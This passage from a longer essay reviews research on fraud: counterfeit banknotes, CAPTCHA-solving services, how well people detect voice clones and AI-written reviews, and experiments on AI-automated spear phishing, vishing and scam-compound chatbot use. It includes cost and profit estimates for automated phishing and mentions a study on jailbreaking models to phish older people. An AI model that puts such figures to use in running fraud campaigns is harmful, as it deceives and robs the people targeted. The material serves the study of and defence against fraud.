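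*The Canadian Journey*, by Moxley, Meubus and Brown, three members of the Bank's staff, describes how the Bank left itself exposed. From 1989 its higher-value notes carried a foil patch that changed colour when tilted, which copiers could not reproduce. The patch held off counterfeiters for most of the 1990s. But counterfeiting was low, the government was cutting costs, and some people expected debit cards to replace cash, so the Bank looked for cheaper and longer-lasting notes. It planned to print them on a new material, plastic between two sheets of paper, but the owner of the technology withdrew the offer in December 1999. The new $10 note came out in January 2001 on ordinary cotton paper, with shiny maple leaves as an improvised substitute for the missing feature. By 2004 there were 1,292 fake $10 notes for every million genuine ones.

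The gap between the two countries was smaller than these rates suggest. Canadian fakes in 2004 came to at least $280 for every million dollars in genuine notes. The American figure of $78 for 2005 is measured against all dollars worldwide, and Judson cites estimates that between half and two-thirds of them are abroad. Measured only against dollars at home, it would be roughly $160–230. Canada's problem was worse, but its rapid growth, in notes that people used every day, is more striking.

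The Bank then added a holographic stripe, a watermark and a colour-changing thread to its notes, one denomination after another. RCMP counts of fakes passed each year allow a comparison between notes that already had these features and notes that didn't.

| Note | New features from | Fakes passed, 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | November 2006 | 13,932 | 13,202 | 16,813 |
| $10 | 2005 | 123,400 | 164,982 | 64,301 |
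| $20 | 2004 | 360,160 | 166,103 | 171,690 |
| $50 | 2004 | 22,052 | 28,940 | 18,749 |
| $100 | 2004 | 33,424 | 29,068 | 15,527 |

Fakes of the $20 note fell by more than half in the year after its redesign. Fakes of the $10 note, which had not yet been redesigned, rose by a third, then fell by about 60% in the year after its own redesign. Counterfeiters of both notes had the same printers and faced the same police, so this is good evidence that the redesign mattered. Some counterfeiters also seem to have switched from the $20 to the $10, though the rise in fake $10s was only about a fifth as large as the fall in fake $20s. The $50 doesn't fit the pattern, since fakes of it rose in 2005 despite its new features.

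By 2010 there were 35 fakes per million notes. Most of the fall therefore came before the Bank began introducing Canada's plastic notes in 2011, although people often credit those notes for it. In 2021 the rate was 7 per million, against a target of no more than 30, according to *Counterfeit currency*, an article in the Canadian police magazine *Blue Line*.

Counterfeiting has since risen again. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* gives a provisional count of 42,175 fakes passed in 2025, nearly double the year before. Offset presses produced 60% of them, up from about 1% of detected fakes in 2016. Professional offset printing became the main method again once amateurs with ink-jet printers could no longer make good enough notes.

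### What redesign, copier controls, policing and public habits contributed

The case for redesign is weaker in the United States. New $100 notes with a watermark and colour-shifting ink came out in 1996. Federal Reserve machines found 57 suspected fakes per million $100 notes that year and fewer than 8 in 2023. But the fakes that reach those machines have usually got past a shop and a bank, so they are mostly the better ones. Amateur counterfeits kept increasing for years after the redesign. Judson classes nearly 90% of fake notes of $20 or less as low quality, with few or no attempts to copy the security features, which can't stop a fake if nobody checks for them.

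Copier makers voluntarily marked each copy with tiny dots that identified the machine, a step the Secret Service described at the 1998 hearing as quite effective. Manufacturers also designed copiers, and later printers and image software, to recognise banknotes and block their reproduction. Canadian notes had carried hidden patterns for this purpose since the series that began in 1986, but Moxley and colleagues write that machines able to read them took some time to spread. By 2005 copiers and similar machines accounted for only $2.2 million of the fakes passed in the United States, against $29.2 million from ink-jet printers. The controls on copiers may explain this difference, but the much lower price of ink-jet printers could also explain it on its own.

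Policing became less effective against the new offenders, as the 1993 committee had expected. In 1995 agents seized 70% of domestic counterfeits before they reached the public, but by the time of the Boston Fed article they seized only 26%. Amateurs printed what they needed and kept no stock to seize. This also kept their sentences light, because the sentencing guidelines were based on the amount of fake money involved. At the 1998 hearing, the Secret Service agent described a man in Virginia who was pleased to learn that he might face federal charges, because the guidelines were so lenient.

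Although millions of homes had a suitable printer, a few groups were responsible for much of the counterfeiting, and these larger operations remained vulnerable to the police. The RCMP reported that fake notes dried up in Winnipeg after police arrested one ringleader in 2005. A single investigation in British Columbia accounted for about a fifth of the value of Canadian fakes that police and banks recorded in 2004. Canada's three specialist enforcement teams date only from 2006, so they can't have caused the decline in counterfeiting in 2005.

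How carefully people examined their cash may have mattered most for crude fakes. In fiscal 2005, digital notes made up 56% of the value of counterfeit dollars passed in the United States but only 0.8% of the value passed abroad, although printers were much the same everywhere by then. The National Research Council noted that foreign cash handlers generally examine dollars more carefully, so counterfeiters there have to invest in better notes. Foreign records are poor, but missing records would distort the share only if people abroad were especially likely to leave bad fakes unreported. The $100 note is also more common abroad, while amateurs prefer the $20, which may explain part of the gap.

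Americans had little reason to look closely, because whoever identifies a fake loses its value. One New Yorker who found a counterfeit $5 bill told Fox News about trying to spend it. A cab driver handed it back, but a laundromat took it without checking. According to Judson, some shops now tell staff not to challenge customers over suspect notes because a confrontation could cost far more than the note.

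These effects are hard to separate. The National Research Council drew up a model in which fake notes flow from production to a stockpile, into circulation and out of it, with some removed at each stage. The amount seized was known, but the share of attempts to pass a fake note that succeed was not, so the model could not be used to measure how much any one measure achieved. Canada also took several measures at once. Between 2002 and 2006 it redesigned its notes, withdrew old ones, trained shop staff and pressed courts to treat counterfeiting more seriously. The RCMP gives another explanation for the fall in counterfeiting, a boom in card fraud. In Edmonton, where counterfeiting had halved since 2005, criminals appeared to be moving to credit and debit cards. To the extent that they did, the fall in fake notes overstates the fall in total harm.

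Having to pass the notes also limited amateurs, whatever the authorities did. The Boston Fed article opens with three friends who each paid for a hamburger with a homemade $20 bill. The cashier accepted all three, but police caught the friends almost at once because three fakes were in the same drawer on the same day. Someone who prints a thousand notes still has to find about a thousand inattentive people to take them. Once printing became easy, passing was probably the limiting step for amateurs, which would explain why growth slowed as early as 1998, before the redesigned $20 came out.

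Keeping counterfeiting down was also expensive. Canada's plastic notes cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for paper notes, though the plastic ones last at least 3.5 times as long. Banks, shops and makers of vending machines spent an estimated $100 million adapting their equipment, according to the Bank of Canada. That is nearly eight times the face value of the fakes Canadians accepted in the worst year.

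### Puzzles that software was supposed to fail

A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, originally a string of distorted letters, that a website visitor has to solve before opening an account or posting a comment. It keeps out programs that would otherwise pose as people and open accounts by the thousand, but only while people can solve the puzzle and software can't.

Spammers got past the puzzles without better software. Motoyama and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that send the puzzles to low-paid workers, who type in the answers within seconds. A thousand answers cost as little as a dollar. Programs that could read some of the puzzles were also on sale, but a site could defeat them by changing the distortion, while workers could read the new version immediately. Spammers could get in even though the test worked as designed, because a person was solving each puzzle for them.

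Motoyama and colleagues therefore treated a CAPTCHA as a charge on each attempt at abuse. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the charge had become so small that it stopped only the least profitable kinds.

A few years later, software could solve the puzzles too. In 2014 Google, which supplied puzzles to many other websites, reported that its own programs could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Free answers could save little for spammers who were already paying only a tenth of a cent for each one. Any new abuse would have to come from schemes that even this small fee had made unprofitable.

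Google replaced the letters with a tick box for many visitors that same year, and relied more on signs such as how a visitor behaved on the page. A 2018 version gives the website a score for each visitor and doesn't need a puzzle. Google could make such changes across many websites at once. By contrast, the Bank of Canada adopted its new strategy in 2002, issued the first of the stronger notes in 2004, and still had old ones in circulation at the end of 2006.

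The newer checks can also inconvenience honest visitors. Someone who blocks tracking cookies or shares an internet connection with many strangers gives the website less evidence that they are an ordinary person, and may have to prove it more often.

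## Experiments on telling real from fake

Cashiers who accept a homemade $20 bill often haven't looked at it, so counterfeiting figures are a poor measure of how well people can spot a fake when they try. Experiments with voices, product reviews and faces measure this more directly. Most test one set of fakes once, but the best evidence of change over time comes from an online listening game that researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, ran for studies in 2021 and 2026, with much newer fakes in the second.

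### A listening game with newer fakes

In each round of the game, a player hears one clip, replays it as often as they like and judges whether it is real or fake. The game then gives the right answer. It plays the fakes that have fooled the most people more often, so players are scored on a deliberately difficult selection. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) tested 472 players on 13 systems that produce artificial speech, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) tested 1,768 players on 138.

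| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. In 2026 players called 35.9% of the real clips fake, so

d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

c = −½ [0.56 − 0.36] = −0.10

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in artificial speech as well as they did in 2021 but have become more sceptical of real recordings. Almost the whole fall in accuracy is on real clips, but players who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes. The 2026 players wrongly called 35.9% of real clips fake. At the 2021 sensitivity, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%, which suggests that they had become worse at telling the two apart.

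So players did get worse at telling real clips from fake ones. With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer, they would have been right about 67.7% of the time on both kinds of clip. Lower sensitivity therefore explains about five of the 8.6 points they lost on real clips. The rest came from a new tendency to answer "fake", which also recovered 3.5 points on the fakes, so that score hardly changed.

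Players may also have had a good reason to lean towards "fake". The game is designed to play real clips half the time, but overall accuracy in 2026 was 68.7%, closer to the score on fakes than to the score on real clips, and that figure is possible only if about 65% of the judgements concerned fakes. The scores for the different types of system imply the same share. If players heard nearly two fakes for every real clip, and learned the answer each time, it made sense to guess "fake" when in doubt. At that ratio, a player with a d′ of 0.92 would have been right most often with a criterion of about −0.67, much further towards "fake" than the players went.

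The real clips also changed, from one research collection in 2021 to three others in 2026. The new ones may sound odder, which matters a lot because the main finding is about real clips. The 2021 players were more practised, with about 32 rounds each against 20, partly because the researchers required at least ten rounds in 2021 but only five in 2026. Beyond that, nobody knows how the two groups compare, since the players chose to take part. Playing the 2021 clips to new players would separate most of these explanations.

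Practice seems to have become less useful. In 2021, players who completed at least 20 rounds improved from 67% correct in their first ten rounds to a plateau of about 80%. In 2026, players got 67% right in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 got 71%. The older fakes probably had flaws that people could learn to recognise.

How often players caught fakes depended heavily on the type of system that made them. Players in 2026 caught 86% of the fakes from the ASVspoof 5 research collection and about 75% from an older family of speech programs. They caught 66% from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as chatbots build text, and only 61% from commercial services. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such a service.) Using the same results for real clips, 61% gives a d′ of about 0.65. The average for all 138 systems therefore understates how well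 a fraudster could do by picking a good one.

Good fakes already existed in 2021, when players were right only 50–60% of the time on the two hardest systems. The main change since then is that more people can get comparable systems. ElevenLabs, which sells artificial voices, now offers cloning for as little as $5 a month.

### Clones of particular people

A fraudster who imitates someone's relative needs the listener both to recognise the voice and to believe that a human is speaking. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested these two judgements separately, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans' voices.

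In the recognition test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When both clips came from the same real speaker, the typical listener always answered "same". When one clip was a clone, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people whose voices a computer had matched as similar. Clones therefore pass for the real speaker much more often than similar-sounding strangers do, and a stranger of the right sex and accent was roughly what CallService.biz could offer.

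Another 300 people judged single clips as real or artificial. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. Many listeners relied on background noise, which did not help.

Later clones did better. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners in the UK called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings human. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A second group of 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with artificial voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular. They called 41% of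 the artificial voices and 81% of the real ones human.

One group accepted 81% of the real voices and the other only 62%, because the second group heard them alongside more convincing fakes. Growing public distrust of recordings cannot explain the gap, since both groups took the test on the same day in October 2024. A difference in how readily the groups answered "human" cannot explain much of it either, because both leaned towards that answer by similar amounts. Better fakes may have had a similar effect in the Fraunhofer game.

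Lavan and colleagues chose clones without obvious faults and removed breaths and clicks from every recording. A careful fraudster might well do the same to the fakes, but the cleaning probably also made the real voices sound less real.

### Does knowing the speaker help?

There is surprisingly little evidence that people are harder to fool with an imitation of a voice they know well. Familiarity should help, because a grandmother can compare the caller with a voice she has known for twenty years, while a stranger can only compare the caller with a voice heard a minute ago.

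López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. People were right 76.7% of the time about voices they knew and 73.9% about voices they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few listeners and only 20 clips, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from knowing the voice. People also know a celebrity's voice much less well than a close relative's, so the result may not apply to relatives.

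Other results conflict. López-Jareño and colleagues cite a survey of 200 people who judged unfamiliar voices correctly about 50% of the time and familiar ones 80%. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier experiments. In one, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice, and listeners who knew the professor recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time.

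*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closer to the situation of a relative hearing a cloned voice, because its 47 main participants judged clones of a friend. They rated the clones as no more trustworthy, attractive or competent than recordings of the friend, and sometimes less. Strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the recordings. People who know a voice seem to notice that something is off, but the participants only rated the voices and did not have to decide whether a call was genuine.

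Gohsen and colleagues let 30 people get used to the voices of four American and British newsreaders before testing them on clones made with free software. The table compares this experiment with the other voice tests. All d′ and c values come from the average scores.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71% | 64% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
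| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61% | 64% | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 62% | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, newsreaders | 63% | 70% | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 71% | 78% | 1.31 | +0.10 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 51% | 63% | 0.36 | +0.14 |

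*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) rightly describes unaided listeners as unreliable, but how unreliable they are depends heavily on the material. López-Jareño and colleagues used the same software to clone voices from interviews and audiobooks. Listeners found the interview clones much easier to detect, probably because people hesitate and trail off in conversation and the software copies this badly. A long conversation with a clone should therefore be riskier for a fraudster than a short prepared message.

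Only the group playing the Fraunhofer game leaned towards "fake", and that game gave players feedback and apparently too many fakes. If people in general had become very sceptical of recorded speech, the other recent groups should have leaned the same way.

### Voices reading scam scripts

Most listening tests use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of four scam calls, about a bank account, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize. Two human speakers and two artificial voices read the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Every voice read the same scripted "um"s and pauses.

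The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as significantly worse than guessing. That comparison isn't fair, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The more useful result is their estimate of d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell the two kinds of clip apart, which was approximately zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight artificial clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

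The listeners' explanations help account for this. They took stumbles and filler words as signs of a person, and smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. But the stumbles were in the script, so they did not help tell the two apart. A human reading somebody else's "um" aloud may even sound less natural than usual. Some listeners instead assumed that a call from a bank would be automated. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes did about as badly as the others.

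The experiment used only 22 listeners and four voices, so a different choice of voices could have changed the result. The artificial voices were stock ones that didn't imitate anyone. The experiment is therefore relevant to fake calls from the tax office, where the victim has never heard the supposed caller, but not to calls that imitate a relative.

### Product reviews

Readers of product reviews do no better at telling real from fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Amazon customers wrote half of the reviews, and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half, with instructions to match the length, tone and occasional mistakes of real reviews.

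In the first study, 288 people in the UK judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time. They identified 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes (d′ = 0.04). They did better on the real reviews only because they tended to answer "real" (criterion = +0.39). Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident readers were no more accurate.

The star rating strongly influenced readers, who tended to think reviews with high ratings were fake whether or not they were. Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias towards praise that seems too good to be true. The bias counts against honest praise as much as fake praise, so it doesn't show that readers can detect fakes. It suggests that a fake complaint about a competitor's product would fool readers more easily than fake praise for one's own.

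In the second study, seven AI models judged each review three times, and their accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%. Grok-3 called every review real. ChatGPT o1 identified only one of its own 25 reviews as fake, and in only one of three tries. The third study compared how people and models judged reviews. The models took length and detail as signs that a review was real, which helped them with the real reviews and misled them about the fakes. These models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

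The experiment differs somewhat from actual review fraud. It treated only AI-written reviews as fake, so a review that a seller had bought from a real person would have counted as real, and Amazon's collection may well contain some. Readers saw the review and the product details, but not a "Verified Purchase" label or the reviewer's other posts. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites can be trusted only if they reliably verify purchases.

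### Faces and documents

People have been poor judges of artificial faces for several years. Barrington and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, as evidence that people do no better than chance with portrait photographs. However, in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (2024), Malinka, Firc and colleagues put accuracy in the second study at around 62%. Lavan and colleagues describe experiments in which people called artificial faces human more often than they did real ones. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies of fakes of all kinds, with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 62% for sound alone.

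These results probably apply to fake profile pictures on dating sites, but they are a weak guide to identity checks, where an examiner also compares the portrait with the person presenting it. Participants in these experiments judged voices, reviews and portraits, but not payslips or receipts. Someone reading a receipt can check whether the figures add up and whether the restaurant exists, and neither check requires skill at spotting fakes by eye. But players of the Fraunhofer game improved because they learned the answer after every clip. An accounts clerk who approves a forged receipt usually never finds out, so years of experience may teach them very little about good forgeries.

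### Surprise, pressure and a bad phone line

In almost all of these experiments, researchers warned people that some of what they would see or hear was fake. Malinka and colleagues gave their 31 participants no such warning and told them that the experiment was a test of voice messages. The researchers exchanged WhatsApp messages with them in a game about facts on different countries. A narrator sent five messages, one of them in an artificial copy of the narrator's voice. Although the researchers had asked the players to report anything unusual, only one noticed the fake.

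Twelve experts had rated the fake's quality as only "fair". In the same team's second experiment, 85 people who knew about the fakes were right between 67% and 94% of the time, depending on the test. The gap between the two experiments is very large, though it can't be put down to the warning alone because they used different recordings.

The criterion, or how readily a listener calls a voice fake, explains much of why surprise matters. In a laboratory, half the clips are fake, so it makes sense to accuse often. In ordinary life nearly every caller is genuine, and few people would want to accuse more than, say, one in 100 genuine callers of being a machine. Someone that cautious would catch about 8% of fakes at the sensitivity of the 2026 game, 13% at the 2021 sensitivity, and about 1% with the clones used by Lavan and colleagues.

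Victims are also under pressure, which researchers can't easily reproduce. Bhatti and colleagues ended their scripts before the caller asked for anything, to avoid distressing people. Gohsen and colleagues tested a mild distraction. Their listeners were right 68% of the time when they only listened, and 66% when they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. But 19 of the 30 found the double task no harder than listening alone, so it didn't reproduce the pressure of a call about a grandchild in jail. The same people were right 75% of the time when they watched news footage while listening, perhaps because that test came last and they had practised.

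Phone calls should make detection harder too. Most listeners in these experiments heard clean recordings through their own headphones or speakers. Ordinary phone lines cut off high frequencies, where Müller and colleagues note that flaws in artificial speech are often found. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, listeners understood cloned voices better than the human originals by 13.4 percentage points, at every level of background noise. That experiment tested comprehension rather than detection, but it suggests that a bad line could hide a clone's faults while leaving the message clear.

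The people in these experiments were also mostly younger than typical grandparents. Accuracy showed no trend with age in the 2026 game, but that comparison covered only players aged 18 to 49. Accuracy fell with age in the 2021 game and slightly among the readers of reviews. Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners were aged up to 77, found no effect of age.

Listeners on a real call have some advantages over listeners judging a ten-second clip. They can ask questions, and a grandparent may know how a grandson usually talks and whether he is in the country. A voicemail gives them much less information.

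## Experiments on whether better imitation makes people comply

Listeners who judge a ten-second clip don't have to act on their judgment, but a fraud works only if the victim does something. To study what people do, researchers have to deceive them, and they can't take anybody's money. They therefore ask people to do something harmless, such as click a link, install an app or enter an invented password, and most of the evidence is about clicks.

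### Personalised emails

The best-known experiment tested *spear phishing*, the sending of fake messages tailored to the recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities. The volunteers gave their university and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails.

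The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. The first group received a spam email, toned down enough for ordinary email programs to accept it. The second received an invitation, written by phishing specialists, to apply for research assistant posts. For the third, AI software searched the web for information about each person and wrote an individual email without human help. For the fourth, people checked and corrected the software's work.

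In the first group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got the experts' email, 54% of those who got the fully automated one and 56% of those who got the corrected one. The software therefore did about as well as the experts, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. The two 54% figures come from 13 clicks among 24 people and 14 among 26.

The comparison was also uneven. Everyone in the experts' group got the same text, while the software tailored each of its emails. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), mentions that a formatting mistake expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which leaves five clicks among the other 13, or 38%.

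*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on the 7,741 staff of a German university, run as part of its regular training against phishing. For 3,310 people, small AI models on the researchers' own hardware read public web pages and wrote each person a personal email. For another 100, a senior researcher did the same by hand, with five minutes to read and two to write for each person. Everyone else got a generic email written by people or by AI.

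| Share who clicked | 101 recruits | 7,741 university staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Email personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Email personalised by AI and corrected by people | 56% | not tested |
| Email written by experts | 54% (one text for all) | 24.2% (personalised) |

At the German university, the human writer clearly did better than the software. People also did better in an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants, in which the best human-written emails got a click rate of 79% and the best AI-written ones 44%. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest models that an offender could run privately. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles, so today's models might close the gap.

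The generic emails did about equally well whoever wrote them, so better wording alone seems to have achieved little. This isn't a clean test, because the emails had different subjects (a password reset and a staff survey). Personal details made more difference, though less than the table suggests. The personalised emails went only to staff with public web pages, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. About 600 people with public pages also received a generic email, and around 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was about 70% higher than that, whereas Czybik and colleagues report a near-tripling.

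Personalisation barely raised click rates among the third of staff with the most public information, with 6.3% clicking on a personalised email and about 5.5% on a generic one. The models seem to have paraphrased long profiles into vague messages, but written short, specific ones when they had only a few facts about someone.

Consent rules probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%, because they raised compliance in one experiment and lowered it in the other. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails related to their field, so a message about their research was roughly what they expected. The German staff had received a phishing warning a week before the first emails, with training materials and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The rate for employees who neither volunteered nor received a warning is probably somewhere in between. Even the 54% may be low for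 people who read their email, since 41 of the 101 volunteers neither clicked nor claimed their $5 gift card within a week.

### What a cheaper email is worth

If software only matches a skilled person, its advantage has to come from cost. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, though they timed only four cases. The software did the same job for about four cents. They estimated profits by multiplying the chance of a click by the chance that a click brings in money and by the amount, then subtracting the cost, which is much the same calculation as for the false receipt and the payment order.

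| | Human expert | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Average income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Offender's time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour | $1.20 | $98 |
| Share of clicks that must pay to break even | 1 in 65 | 1 in 840 |

These figures use the researchers' middle assumption, that 2.35% of clicks bring in money, at $136 each time. They value the offender's time at $2.25 an hour, the world's average wage. The last row is calculated from the same numbers. An email brings in the same amount on average whoever writes it, so the entire difference in profit comes from sending 60 an hour instead of two. The lower cost also makes it worth pursuing targets with a much lower expected return, which is how a harm threshold would work. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the software costs about $16,120 more, which an offender would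 recover after roughly 10,000 emails.

The weakest number is the 2.35%, the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into results. Heiding and colleagues used it because no credible figure exists for phishing. They also left out the time an offender needs to turn a click into money. If thieves already hold more stolen passwords than they can use, as Florêncio and Herley argue, extra clicks that yield only passwords would bring in almost nothing.

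The model also overstates the time a human expert needs. It counts 30 minutes for every expert email, although the whole group received the same text. Divided among 24 people, that is 75 seconds each, hardly slower than the software. Automated personalisation should therefore save the most time when the targets have little in common.

In the German experiment, the software needed about 45 seconds and three cents per email, while the human writer needed seven minutes. Someone trying to get into one organisation may need only a single click, and generic emails were already good enough for that. At a click rate of 10%, 22 emails give a 90% chance of at least one click, and at 4% it takes 57. Cheap personalisation should matter more to offenders who profit from each victim separately.

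### Text messages and older volunteers

Experiments with text messages are much smaller. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, asked 25 people for details such as their job and hobbies, then showed each person 12 fake texts written for them. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote some of the texts, and students working under time pressure wrote the rest. Participants ranked the texts and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of the AI texts and 21% of the students' texts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

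The researchers relied on stated intentions because they wanted informed consent, which rules out surprising participants. Someone calmly ranking a dozen texts knows what they are, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people would click on a real one. They are better evidence of which texts are more convincing. Texts about the person's job did best, ahead of those about hobbies or social media posts. The students were also beginners, so the result doesn't show that AI can beat a practised scammer.

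Many warnings about AI fraud focus on older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three over a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails.

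Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as compromised, but they had only opened a web page that explained the study. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether AI made any difference. It does show that some older people will click on AI-written emails. One who clicked was a retired physician, aged 85, who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

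### Automated phone calls

The largest experiment on phone calls is a role-play. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by voice), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 people online to act as the secretary of an invented company. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI software. Two callers asked for public information. The third asked for a secret, either the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all invented for the experiment.

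Of the 240 people, 124 gave the secret away, and the proportion depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers told 60 people only to be professional, and 46 of them (77%) gave it away. They told another 60 that the company had already received such calls and that its staff were responsible for protecting its information, and 20 of those (33%) gave it away. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

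The 77% is probably too high for real secrets, because the participants were playing a helpful secretary and had nothing of their own to lose. The fall to 33% may partly reflect people following their instructions more closely rather than becoming more alert. Because no human callers took part, the experiment can't show whether the software was more or less persuasive than a person. Bhatti and colleagues compared human and artificial voices but never asked their listeners to do anything. A single experiment is still needed that compares human and artificial callers and measures whether people comply.

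The more useful finding is that obtaining a secret from someone who picked up the phone cost about a dollar, without the live caller that a scam call once needed to answer questions. Offenders would also have to pay for calls that people don't answer or hang up on at once.

Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, rather than refusing outright, and the software ended the call. A better voice would not have helped in either case. The software also did slightly worse in longer calls. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong, but callers who succeed quickly also have no reason to stay on the line.

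### How scam compounds divide the work

Romance baiting is a slow fraud in which someone befriends a stranger online, often as a possible partner, and over weeks or months steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of it comes from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals hold trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these insiders, 115 had low-level jobs and were mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, and took notes instead of recording anyone.

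The insiders described three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as a text to a "wrong number", and find out who has money and seems receptive. They drop anyone who rarely replies or keeps raising doubts, as Herley's theory predicts when people do the talking. In the second, they build trust through daily messages, using a script and an invented character. One Malaysian survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". In the third, a senior operator takes over and persuades the victim to invest.

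In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The remaining 13% handled the investment stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues conclude that software could do most of the work. The 87% figure comes from a single division, but it is supported by staffing records and not just memory, and the other interviews describe the same split between junior and senior workers.

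All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, polish their wording and draft replies. Some groups had begun to automate the opening messages, but nobody described a group that had completely automated the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that AI models still cost more than trafficked workers.

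That is hard to reconcile with Squire's simulated furniture sellers, which cost a few cents or less per completed sale. But those conversations lasted a few messages, and a weeks-long friendship needs far more text. The insiders were also describing 2024 and 2025, and the price may have fallen enough since to change the answer. Until it falls that far, AI in the compounds is mostly substitution. Even so, it lets workers write to people whose languages they don't speak, and some of those people would be additional victims.

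### A week with two strangers

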